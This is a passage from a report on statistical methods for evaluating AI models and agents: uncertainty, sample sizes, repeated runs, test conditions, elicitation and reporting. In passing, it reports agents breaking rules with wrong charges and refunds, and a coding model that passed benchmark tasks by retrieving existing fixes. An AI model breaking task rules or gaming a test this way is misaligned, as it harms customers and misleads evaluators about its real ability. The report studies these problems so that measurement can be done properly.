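Related items give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. MGSM, for example, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 maths problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. For such benchmarks, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how closely results agree within each group of related items. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error for MGSM was 1.9 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3 for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.1 for RACE-H, another reading test.

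When every group has the same number of items, *m*, and results within a group have correlation ρ, a shortcut from survey research gives the loss. The benchmark is worth its number of items divided by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this kind of correction on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each grade-school problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much one small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

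The correlation within a template was about 0.74. If the baker benchmark's 200 questions were ten versions each of 20 stories, with the same correlation, they would give as much information as about 26 independent questions (200 ÷ 7.7). The interval around a score of 82% would then grow from about ±5 points to about ±15.

Grouping matters much less for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu found that the typical correlation within projects was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. Evaluators can estimate this loss from earlier systems' results before they run anything. Results from ten systems predicted the typical effect on 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Evaluators can't estimate the loss from a single-project test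 alone, because its results don't show how projects differ.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose one model scores 80% on 500 items and another scores 77%. If all anyone knows is the two scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500 + 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.6 points

The 95% interval for the three-point gap is then about 3 ± 5.1 points, or −2.1 to 8.1, so the lower-scoring model could easily be the better one.

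A paired comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same items. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the gap, so the uncertainty comes from the items on which they disagree. Two models that find the same items hard will disagree less often, and the interval shrinks:

| Correlation between the models' results | Items only the 80% model gets right | Items only the 77% model gets right | 95% interval for the gap |
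|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 77 | −2.1 to 8.1 points |
| 0.5 | 50 | 35 | −0.6 to 6.6 points |
| 0.74 | 30 | 15 | 0.4 to 5.6 points |

The gap is 15 items in every row, but at a correlation of 0.74 the interval no longer includes zero, so the gap becomes statistically significant without any extra testing.

A correlation of 0.5 between two models' item scores is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error of the difference was usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies. When a company publishes only headline scores, readers can therefore roughly check the gap between two models against the standard error of one model's score. The exact paired calculation requires each model's result on each item. If a report doesn't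 include those results, Miller recommends that it give the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

### How many items to plan for

Before choosing a benchmark, evaluators should work out how small a gap it can detect. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a gap that really exists. A common standard is 80% power with a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. Under this standard,

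*n* = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one item ÷ gap²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For two models near 80% with unrelated results, the variance is about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. Detecting a one-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.32 ÷ 0.01², or about 25,000 items. Pairing halves the number of items if the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5.

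| Gap between two scores near 80% | Items needed, unpaired | Items needed, paired, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 points | 250 | 130 |

These figures assume independent items and one answer per item. The few thousand items that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend would be enough to detect a one-point gap only if the two models' item scores were highly correlated, at about 0.88 for 3,000 items.

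Detecting a three-point gap between two models that score near 80% takes about 1,400 items, with one right-or-wrong answer per item. Miller's suggested minimum of 1,000 items for new benchmarks is therefore somewhat low. It is based on an example in which a three-point gap takes 969 items, but the example assumes that evaluators know each model's exact chance of success on each item. Miller also uses a variance of 1/9 in the example, although the stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12. Correcting this reduces the 969 to about 730 under the same assumption.

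Some standard sample-size calculators make it easy to get half the correct number of items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of comparing scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, which requires 1,028 items. Three common tools give the size of one of two independent groups, and a user who multiplies that by 1 − 0.3 to account for pairing gets 515.

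Kotawala also checked whether public leaderboards had enough items for the gaps they displayed. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has 12,032 items, yet four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. On an older leaderboard, all seven gaps of two points or less were too small, and all 23 gaps above five points were large enough. Detection with 80% power requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, while statistical significance requires only 1.96, so a gap can be significant and still fall short of this standard.

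When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six. One of the two extra pairs was 6.6 points apart, but much of that gap came from particular subjects. Qiu found a similar effect on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw. Grouping by subject therefore makes sense for a claim about new subjects, but not for a claim about more questions on the same 14 subjects.

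Leaderboards also involve many comparisons at once. With 40 comparisons between equally good models, a 5% significance level would produce two false alarms on average. The simplest adjustment roughly doubles the number of items needed.

### What a smaller benchmark can show

If two models' results correlate at 0.5, a benchmark with 500 items can detect a five-point gap, and one with 130 can detect a ten-point gap. These sizes are enough to tell a good model from a poor one, or to notice that an update has broken something. Small benchmarks can also rule out large differences. In the paired example with a correlation of 0.5, the interval from −0.6 to 6.6 makes it unlikely that the 77% model is ahead by more than a point, though it doesn't show which model is better. A developer who picks that model because it is cheaper would know that it could be almost seven points worse.

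A single success can be informative if nobody could have achieved it by guessing. Wang's example is a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample size of one. Most hard benchmarks aren't like this, and once several models can solve some of the tasks, comparing them requires the usual number of items.

### When to repeat the run

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

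variance of the score = (*V* + *S* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

*V* is how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, *S* is how much its answers to the same item vary on average, and *K* is the number of answers per item. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across items, *V* is 1/12 and *S* is 1/6. On 500 items, the standard error is then 2.2 points with one answer per item and 1.6 points with four. Collecting more answers per item can't bring it below 1.3 points.

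If unused items are available, adding them improves precision more than collecting the same number of answers through repeated runs. In this example, 1,000 items with one answer each give a standard error of 1.6 points, while 200 items with five answers each give 2.4. Repeated runs help with precision mainly when evaluators have run out of items or new ones are expensive to write.

Repeated runs help more in paired comparisons. Two models usually find many of the same items hard, so pairing cancels much of the variation between items, but it can't cancel the random variation in each model's answers. Wang measured both kinds of variation and found that the variation in answers was typically the larger of the two after pairing. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8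 points with it. With pairing and averaging over many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points is enough.

A common mistake is to run a benchmark several times and report only the spread between runs. Wang describes two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. If each model repeats its own answers on every run, the runs show no spread, but the two-question lead could easily disappear on another 100 questions.

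Lowering the temperature to reduce the spread is also a bad idea. Miller shows that this can turn variation between answers to the same item into variation between items, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce. A lower temperature can also change the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested the coding model DeepSWE-preview with a simple scaffold. It solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, where results still varied between runs.

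The study ran all 500 tasks ten times for each of the 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be luck. Small differences early in a run can grow. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of text), then wrote "search" for some code in one run and "check" it in the other. The "search" run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the "check" run searched more widely and solved the task.

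Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median spread, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark.

### These items or all items like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey, et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar items that could have been in it. A written driving test with a published list of questions measures benchmark accuracy, but most claims about a model's ability are about generalized accuracy.

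An average score can be much more uncertain as an estimate for a wider class of tasks than for the tasks tested. With the simple scaffold, the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. For those 500 tasks, the 95% interval around the average is less than a point either way. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the interval for the wider class is about ±3.7 points.

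Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty together. In its simplest form, it resembles the item response formula that Desai and colleagues used, where the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. The method treats the item difficulties as a random sample from a wider distribution, so it can estimate how an AI model would do on new items.

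The method was tested on 22 leading language models using three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

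The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs. Models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions. For a more precise score, an evaluator would gain more from adding questions to the table task, and relatively more from repeating runs on the argument task.

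The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, usually that item difficulties follow a bell curve and that answers are independent once the formula accounts for ability and difficulty. Grouped items violate the second assumption unless the evaluator adds the groups to the formula. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions, but checking them takes statistical skill that many evaluators lack.

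Methods simpler than the mixed model are often enough. For generalized accuracy, the average score with the ordinary standard error gives a valid interval if the items are independent and there are enough of them. When there are several answers per item, the evaluator should average them and calculate the standard error from the item averages. Treating five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results would make the interval too narrow. For benchmark accuracy, the ordinary standard error is too large because it includes variation from the choice of items, so the evaluator should use only the variation between repeated answers to the same item. The mixed model is most useful when there are few items, or when the evaluator wants to know which ones are unusually hard.

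### One success in several attempts, or success every time

An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

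The three ways of scoring repeated attempts at the baker question have standard names: pass@1 for mean accuracy, pass@*k* for at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* for success in all *k*. Evaluators can estimate all three from the same runs. If an agent solves a task in six of ten runs, its pass@1 on that task is 60%. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. Four of these contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116 ÷ 120, or 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20 ÷ 120, or 17%. Evaluators then average each measure over all tasks.

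Bjarnason and colleagues report these results for SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | Mean accuracy | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with a simple scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The other two columns can't be predicted from the mean alone. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

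Reports should state *k*, since a larger *k* raises pass@*k* and lowers pass^*k*. They should also explain how a user would recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with good tests can run an agent five times and keep the patch that passes. A customer who gets five different answers about a refund has no way to pick the right one, so the 52.9% would be of little use.

### Agent reliability

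In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went beyond success rates and defined twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability, which they borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions, then did further runs with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats.

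| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes often varied; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Whether success rates hold up under tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most agents coped well with failures and new formats, but rewording hurt some of them |
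| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence became better calibrated, but on GAIA it got no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

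Their formula for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For example, two agents could each have 60% accuracy. One always solves the same six tasks out of ten and scores 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task and would score 0.04 with very many runs. With five runs, it would score about 0.23 on average, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. Five runs are therefore enough to tell these two agents apart, but they inflate the scores of inconsistent agents.

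Rabanser and colleagues' results show that higher accuracy brought little extra reliability at the levels the tested models had reached. They describe reliability as independent of capability, which is not quite true of consistency, since an agent that solves every task is bound to be consistent. Their comparison between individual models is weaker because, with 26 tasks and a score of 80%, the 95% interval for performance on similar tasks is about ±15 points, and five runs per task can narrow it only partly. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark and an LLM judge for safety, and developers have since released stronger models than the 15 it tested.

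Several of the same researchers drew on an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models, in Princeton University's comment on NIST AI 800-2. The NIST draft presents the number of attempts per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The comment recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement and add reliability to its principles for designing a protocol. It also recommends that evaluators not present a single run as proof that a capability is reliable.

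Running each task several times makes sense for agents that will act without supervision, because one run can't show whether an agent is consistent. Requiring it for every benchmark would sometimes waste money, since an evaluator who only wants to rank two models is usually better off adding new items. Reporting how results vary on each task is useful in either case, because it takes no further testing once the runs exist. For example, an airline can send refunds to its staff if its agent always fails on them, but not if the agent fails on different requests each day.

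## How test conditions change scores, and how to report them

Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score can vary by several points between runs of the same test. A new prompt, a larger budget or different software around the model can change the score by much more. Researchers measure these effects by changing one condition at a time while keeping the model and the items fixed.

### Prompt format

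*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two common ways of asking the same multiple-choice questions. In one, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer text the model gives the highest probability. In the other, the model also sees lettered options and picks one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, switching to lettered options raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about chance level. Llama-2-7B's score hardly changed.

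Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by 10 points in the first format and 46 in the second. These models are long out of date, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to format. But Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions still hurt the performance of some recent agents.

Biderman and colleagues, who develop the benchmark-running program lm-eval, drew on three years of evaluating language models. They report that details of a benchmark get lost each time another team rewrites the original code for newer models. Three versions of the code for MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, gave widely different scores and ranked models differently. Even the final average can differ by several points, depending on whether a team averages over all the questions or over the 57 subjects.

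### Token budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write before testers stop it. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, using an unusually large budget of 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task. AISI also gave agents a tool that compressed their history when it grew too long, so they could keep working. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. An average attempt at the full budget cost about $10.

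Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. For the leading models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

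*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in areas other than hacking. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table compares the study's inference budgets with the largest that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
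|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

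On Terminal-Bench, the token budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they ran out, so the small gain doesn't mean they had reached their limit. HealthBench is much better evidence of a plateau, because 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems.

These gains also depend on how McFadyen and colleagues counted successes. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and they counted the task as solved if any answer was correct. This makes sense for a hacker, who can see when an attack has worked, but not for a patient with a medical question, who may not know which answer is right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. Feedback also increased the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the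 larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they weren't.

Evaluators can use one run to score an agent at every smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends taking a completed run and working out how it would have ended under a lower limit. Because the scores come from the same run, random variation between runs doesn't affect the comparison. This works less well if the agent knows its budget, because it might behave differently when it has little left. For example, Epoch AI reminds the model of its remaining tokens after every turn in its own tests on SWE-bench Verified.

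*Beyond Success Rate* found that spending more raised success on the hacking puzzles in Cybench but not on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. On BOTS v1, the extra money often went to more searches after the agent had missed the key piece of information.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task:

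| Limit per attempt | Total cost if every attempt reaches the limit | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| $6 | $60 | 4 | $15 |
| $20 | $200 | 5 | $40 |

The $6 limit is the best value, and a company that wants to automate the task could stop there. An evaluator measuring the most the agent can do should use a higher limit, because the agent was still solving more at $20.

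### Hardware and access

When an agent writes and runs programs, the computer's limits can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded those amounts, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed them briefly.

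Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points. Up to three times the recommended resources, crashes became rarer but the score didn't clearly change, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra resources helped the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models started by installing a large set of software packages, which used up the memory under strict limits. Others wrote the calculations from scratch and needed far less memory.

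Anthropic recommends setting two resource limits for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher cut-off, chosen so that scores are about the same at both. Terminal-Bench used this method to set the limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points between agents unless the set-ups match, though that threshold comes mostly from one benchmark. On SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, increasing memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points.

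Access to existing solutions can affect scores more than memory does. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran SWE-Bench Pro before and after hiding each project's later history and restricting internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had found that Opus retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes, which account for about 55 points of its score. If the restrictions blocked all such retrieval, Opus could solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, since its score fell by only 14 points.

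The company that hosts a model may also affect its score, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't estimate by how much.

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks they can't get to run. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI leaves out 16. Omitting those 16 could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model passed every other task and would have failed all 16. The real effect is probably far smaller, since agents have solved 11 of the 16 elsewhere.

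### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how efficiently the model and people use their actions. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones, partly because wasted moves lower the score.

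When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave all models the same prompt and the same minimal scaffold. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build scaffolds. For example, with a hand-made scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

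In July, OpenAI objected that the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded its model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The scaffold kept past moves and some brief notes, but deleted the oldest parts once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises the older history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI's headline result combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

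These settings contain no hints about the games, unlike a scaffold written for one particular game. OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and an adapter that uses the provider's own tools for managing long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs of one model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

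| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the standard scaffold, raising effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% with effort set to none. An experiment on reasoning effort would have found a large effect or almost none, depending on the scaffold. Higher effort also cost less, because the model needed fewer moves. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the differences of about a point in the right-hand column mean little.

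In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Both scores are correct, but they answer different questions:

- **70.3%:** How efficiently does the model learn new games through a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, when it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep?
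- **100%:** How efficiently does it learn them when OpenAI's own software preserves its reasoning and summarises its history?

The second score is more useful to a developer who builds on OpenAI's tools, and the first to a researcher who wants to compare models without each company's memory software. Neither shows how well the model would handle a long office project, where it would have to remember different kinds of information.

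The gap between the two scaffolds was 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The smaller gap doesn't show that the newer model depends less on its scaffold, because the adapter score had almost no room to rise. ARC Prize also publishes a summary list with one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, which gives 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and omits the 70.3% it scored with the other scaffold.

Comparing scores from the two scaffolds can be badly misleading. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard scaffold. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

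### Identical conditions or the best for each model

The main argument for identical conditions is that they rule out many explanations, other than capability, for a gap between two models' scores. If one company's engineers spent a month on a scaffold and another's spent a day, the scores would partly reflect the engineers' work. A simple shared scaffold is also easier for outsiders to rerun.

Identical conditions aren't necessarily neutral, though. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded every model's private reasoning, which hurts a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. A shared prompt, memory limit or token budget can favour one model in the same way.

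A model's failure under poor conditions shows little about what it can do, which is a reason to test each model under its best conditions. Another reason is that customers rarely use a model with a minimal scaffold. But nobody can be sure that they have found a model's best conditions, and a company has more reason to look for those that suit its own model than those that suit a rival's. Commercial scaffolds also change often. Epoch AI notes that testing the most advanced capabilities requires products such as Claude Code, which makes results harder to reproduce.

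The choice can reverse a ranking. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists these scores:

| Model | Terminus 2, a shared scaffold | Scaffold from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% (Gemini CLI) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 68.9% (Claude Code) |

Gemini 3 Pro leads by almost 8 points on the shared scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.7 leads by 3 when each model uses its own developer's product. The 3-point lead is small given that each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. These are also leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment, so other settings may have differed. Still, Gemini's result is a reason not to assume that a company's own scaffold is the best one for its model.

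Evaluators who have the resources should report both kinds of score, as ARC Prize now does. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the adapted score for judging what a product can do. Developers who plan to build their own scaffold can also take a large gap between the two scores as a warning that they may get neither result.

Evaluators who can afford to test under only one set of conditions should choose it based on the claim they want to make. To claim that "model A is better than model B at learning new games", they need to test both under the same conditions, or at least put equal effort into improving each. To claim that "product A would do our bookkeeping better than product B", they need to test the two products as the company would use them. For a claim about the most a model can do, they need elicitation, and they have to avoid fooling themselves while doing it.

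### How to elicit without inflating the score

The most common mistake is to try many prompts on a set of items and then report the best result on those same items. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and the evaluator tests them on 100 items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.9 points

If an evaluator tests ten prompts that all have a true score of 60%, and each measured score is independent with a standard error of 4.9 points, the highest score will be on average about 1.54 standard errors, or 7.5 points, above the true score. An evaluator who reports only the highest score would typically report about 67.5% for a prompt that is no better than the other nine.

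The inflation is smaller when all ten prompts run on the same items, because an easy set of items raises every score and doesn't help one prompt beat another. If the results for different prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation is 7.5 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 5.3 points. Using 400 items instead of 100 would halve that. On new items, the winning prompt would average 60%, which is why evaluators need a held-out set.

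The International Network bases its advice on an approach that AISI also uses. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. In practice, the process has five steps:

1. **Decide what may change.** An evaluator might allow new prompts and higher reasoning effort but rule out internet access. It is best to settle this before seeing any scores.

2. **Split the items into three sets with no overlap.** The Network suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. For the 200 questions of the baker benchmark, that could mean 4, 146 and 50. A random split is usually best, but related items should stay in the same set. If ten questions use the same story, tuning on some of them could raise the score on the rest.

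3. **Explore by hand.** The evaluator reads the model's responses to the first few items and looks for misunderstood instructions, refusals and answers in the wrong format. The Network also suggests using this set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores. Five items might expose a badly broken set-up, but they can't reveal a loss of a few points.

4. **Tune.** The evaluator tries different prompts, tools and settings on the tuning set. For each change, the Network wants a record of what it was, the reason for it and its effect, including for settings that the evaluator later discarded.

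5. **Freeze the protocol and run the held-out set.** If the result is disappointing and the evaluator goes back to adjust the prompt, those items have become tuning items, and the next final score needs new ones.

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of items in each set is what matters. With 50 held-out questions and a score near 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points, too wide for most comparisons. An evaluator with 5,000 items could tune on 500 and keep nearly all the rest for the final score. An evaluator with only 200 may do better to tune on similar questions from another source and save the whole benchmark for the final score.

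To compare several models at their best, evaluators should give each the same number of tuning rounds. Otherwise the model tuned the most has an unfair advantage, even if the final scores all come from held-out items.

### What to report

*Evaluation Cards* found that almost all published results lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider needs to repeat the test. The template below covers the settings in this section, and its right-hand column is an invented report for the baker benchmark.

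| What to report | Details to include | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, not just the product name | Model A, version of 2 November 2026 |
| Provider | Who hosted the model, when, and any compression or input limit | The developer's own service, 20 November 2026; no known compression |
| Items | Benchmark version, number used, and reasons for leaving any out | Version 1.1; 50 held-out questions of 200; none left out |
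| Prompts | The full text, and how the evaluator chose it | Prompt 7 of 10 tried on 146 tuning questions; all ten published |
| Tools and scaffold | Tools, internet access, and how the scaffold handles long histories | No tools, internet or scaffold; one question per conversation |
| Effort | Reasoning effort, temperature and other settings for generating text | Medium effort, default temperature |
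| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time, memory and money, and how often the model reached them | 2,000 tokens per question; no response reached the limit |
| Attempts | Attempts per item, any feedback, and which answer counts | One attempt, no feedback |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, attempts to get around them, and refusals | On; no attempts to get around them; no refusals |
| Grader | The marking rule or LLM judge, and how well it agrees with people | A program compares the final number with the key; two people checked all 50 grades and found no errors |
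| Code version | An identifier for the exact code | Commit 4f2c9ab |
| Logs | What the evaluator kept, and who can see it | All responses kept; ten public, the rest open to auditors |
| Cost | The price of the final run and of tuning, with the date of the prices | $0.40 for the final run and about $12 for tuning, at November 2026 prices |
| Result | The score and its uncertainty | 41 of 50, or 82%; 95% interval 69–90% |

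For agents, the budget row needs the most care. A report should give both the guaranteed memory and the cut-off, and whether the agent was told its limits. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, AISI recommends giving scores for a range of budgets. Readers can then tell whether the agent couldn't do the task or just ran out of tokens.

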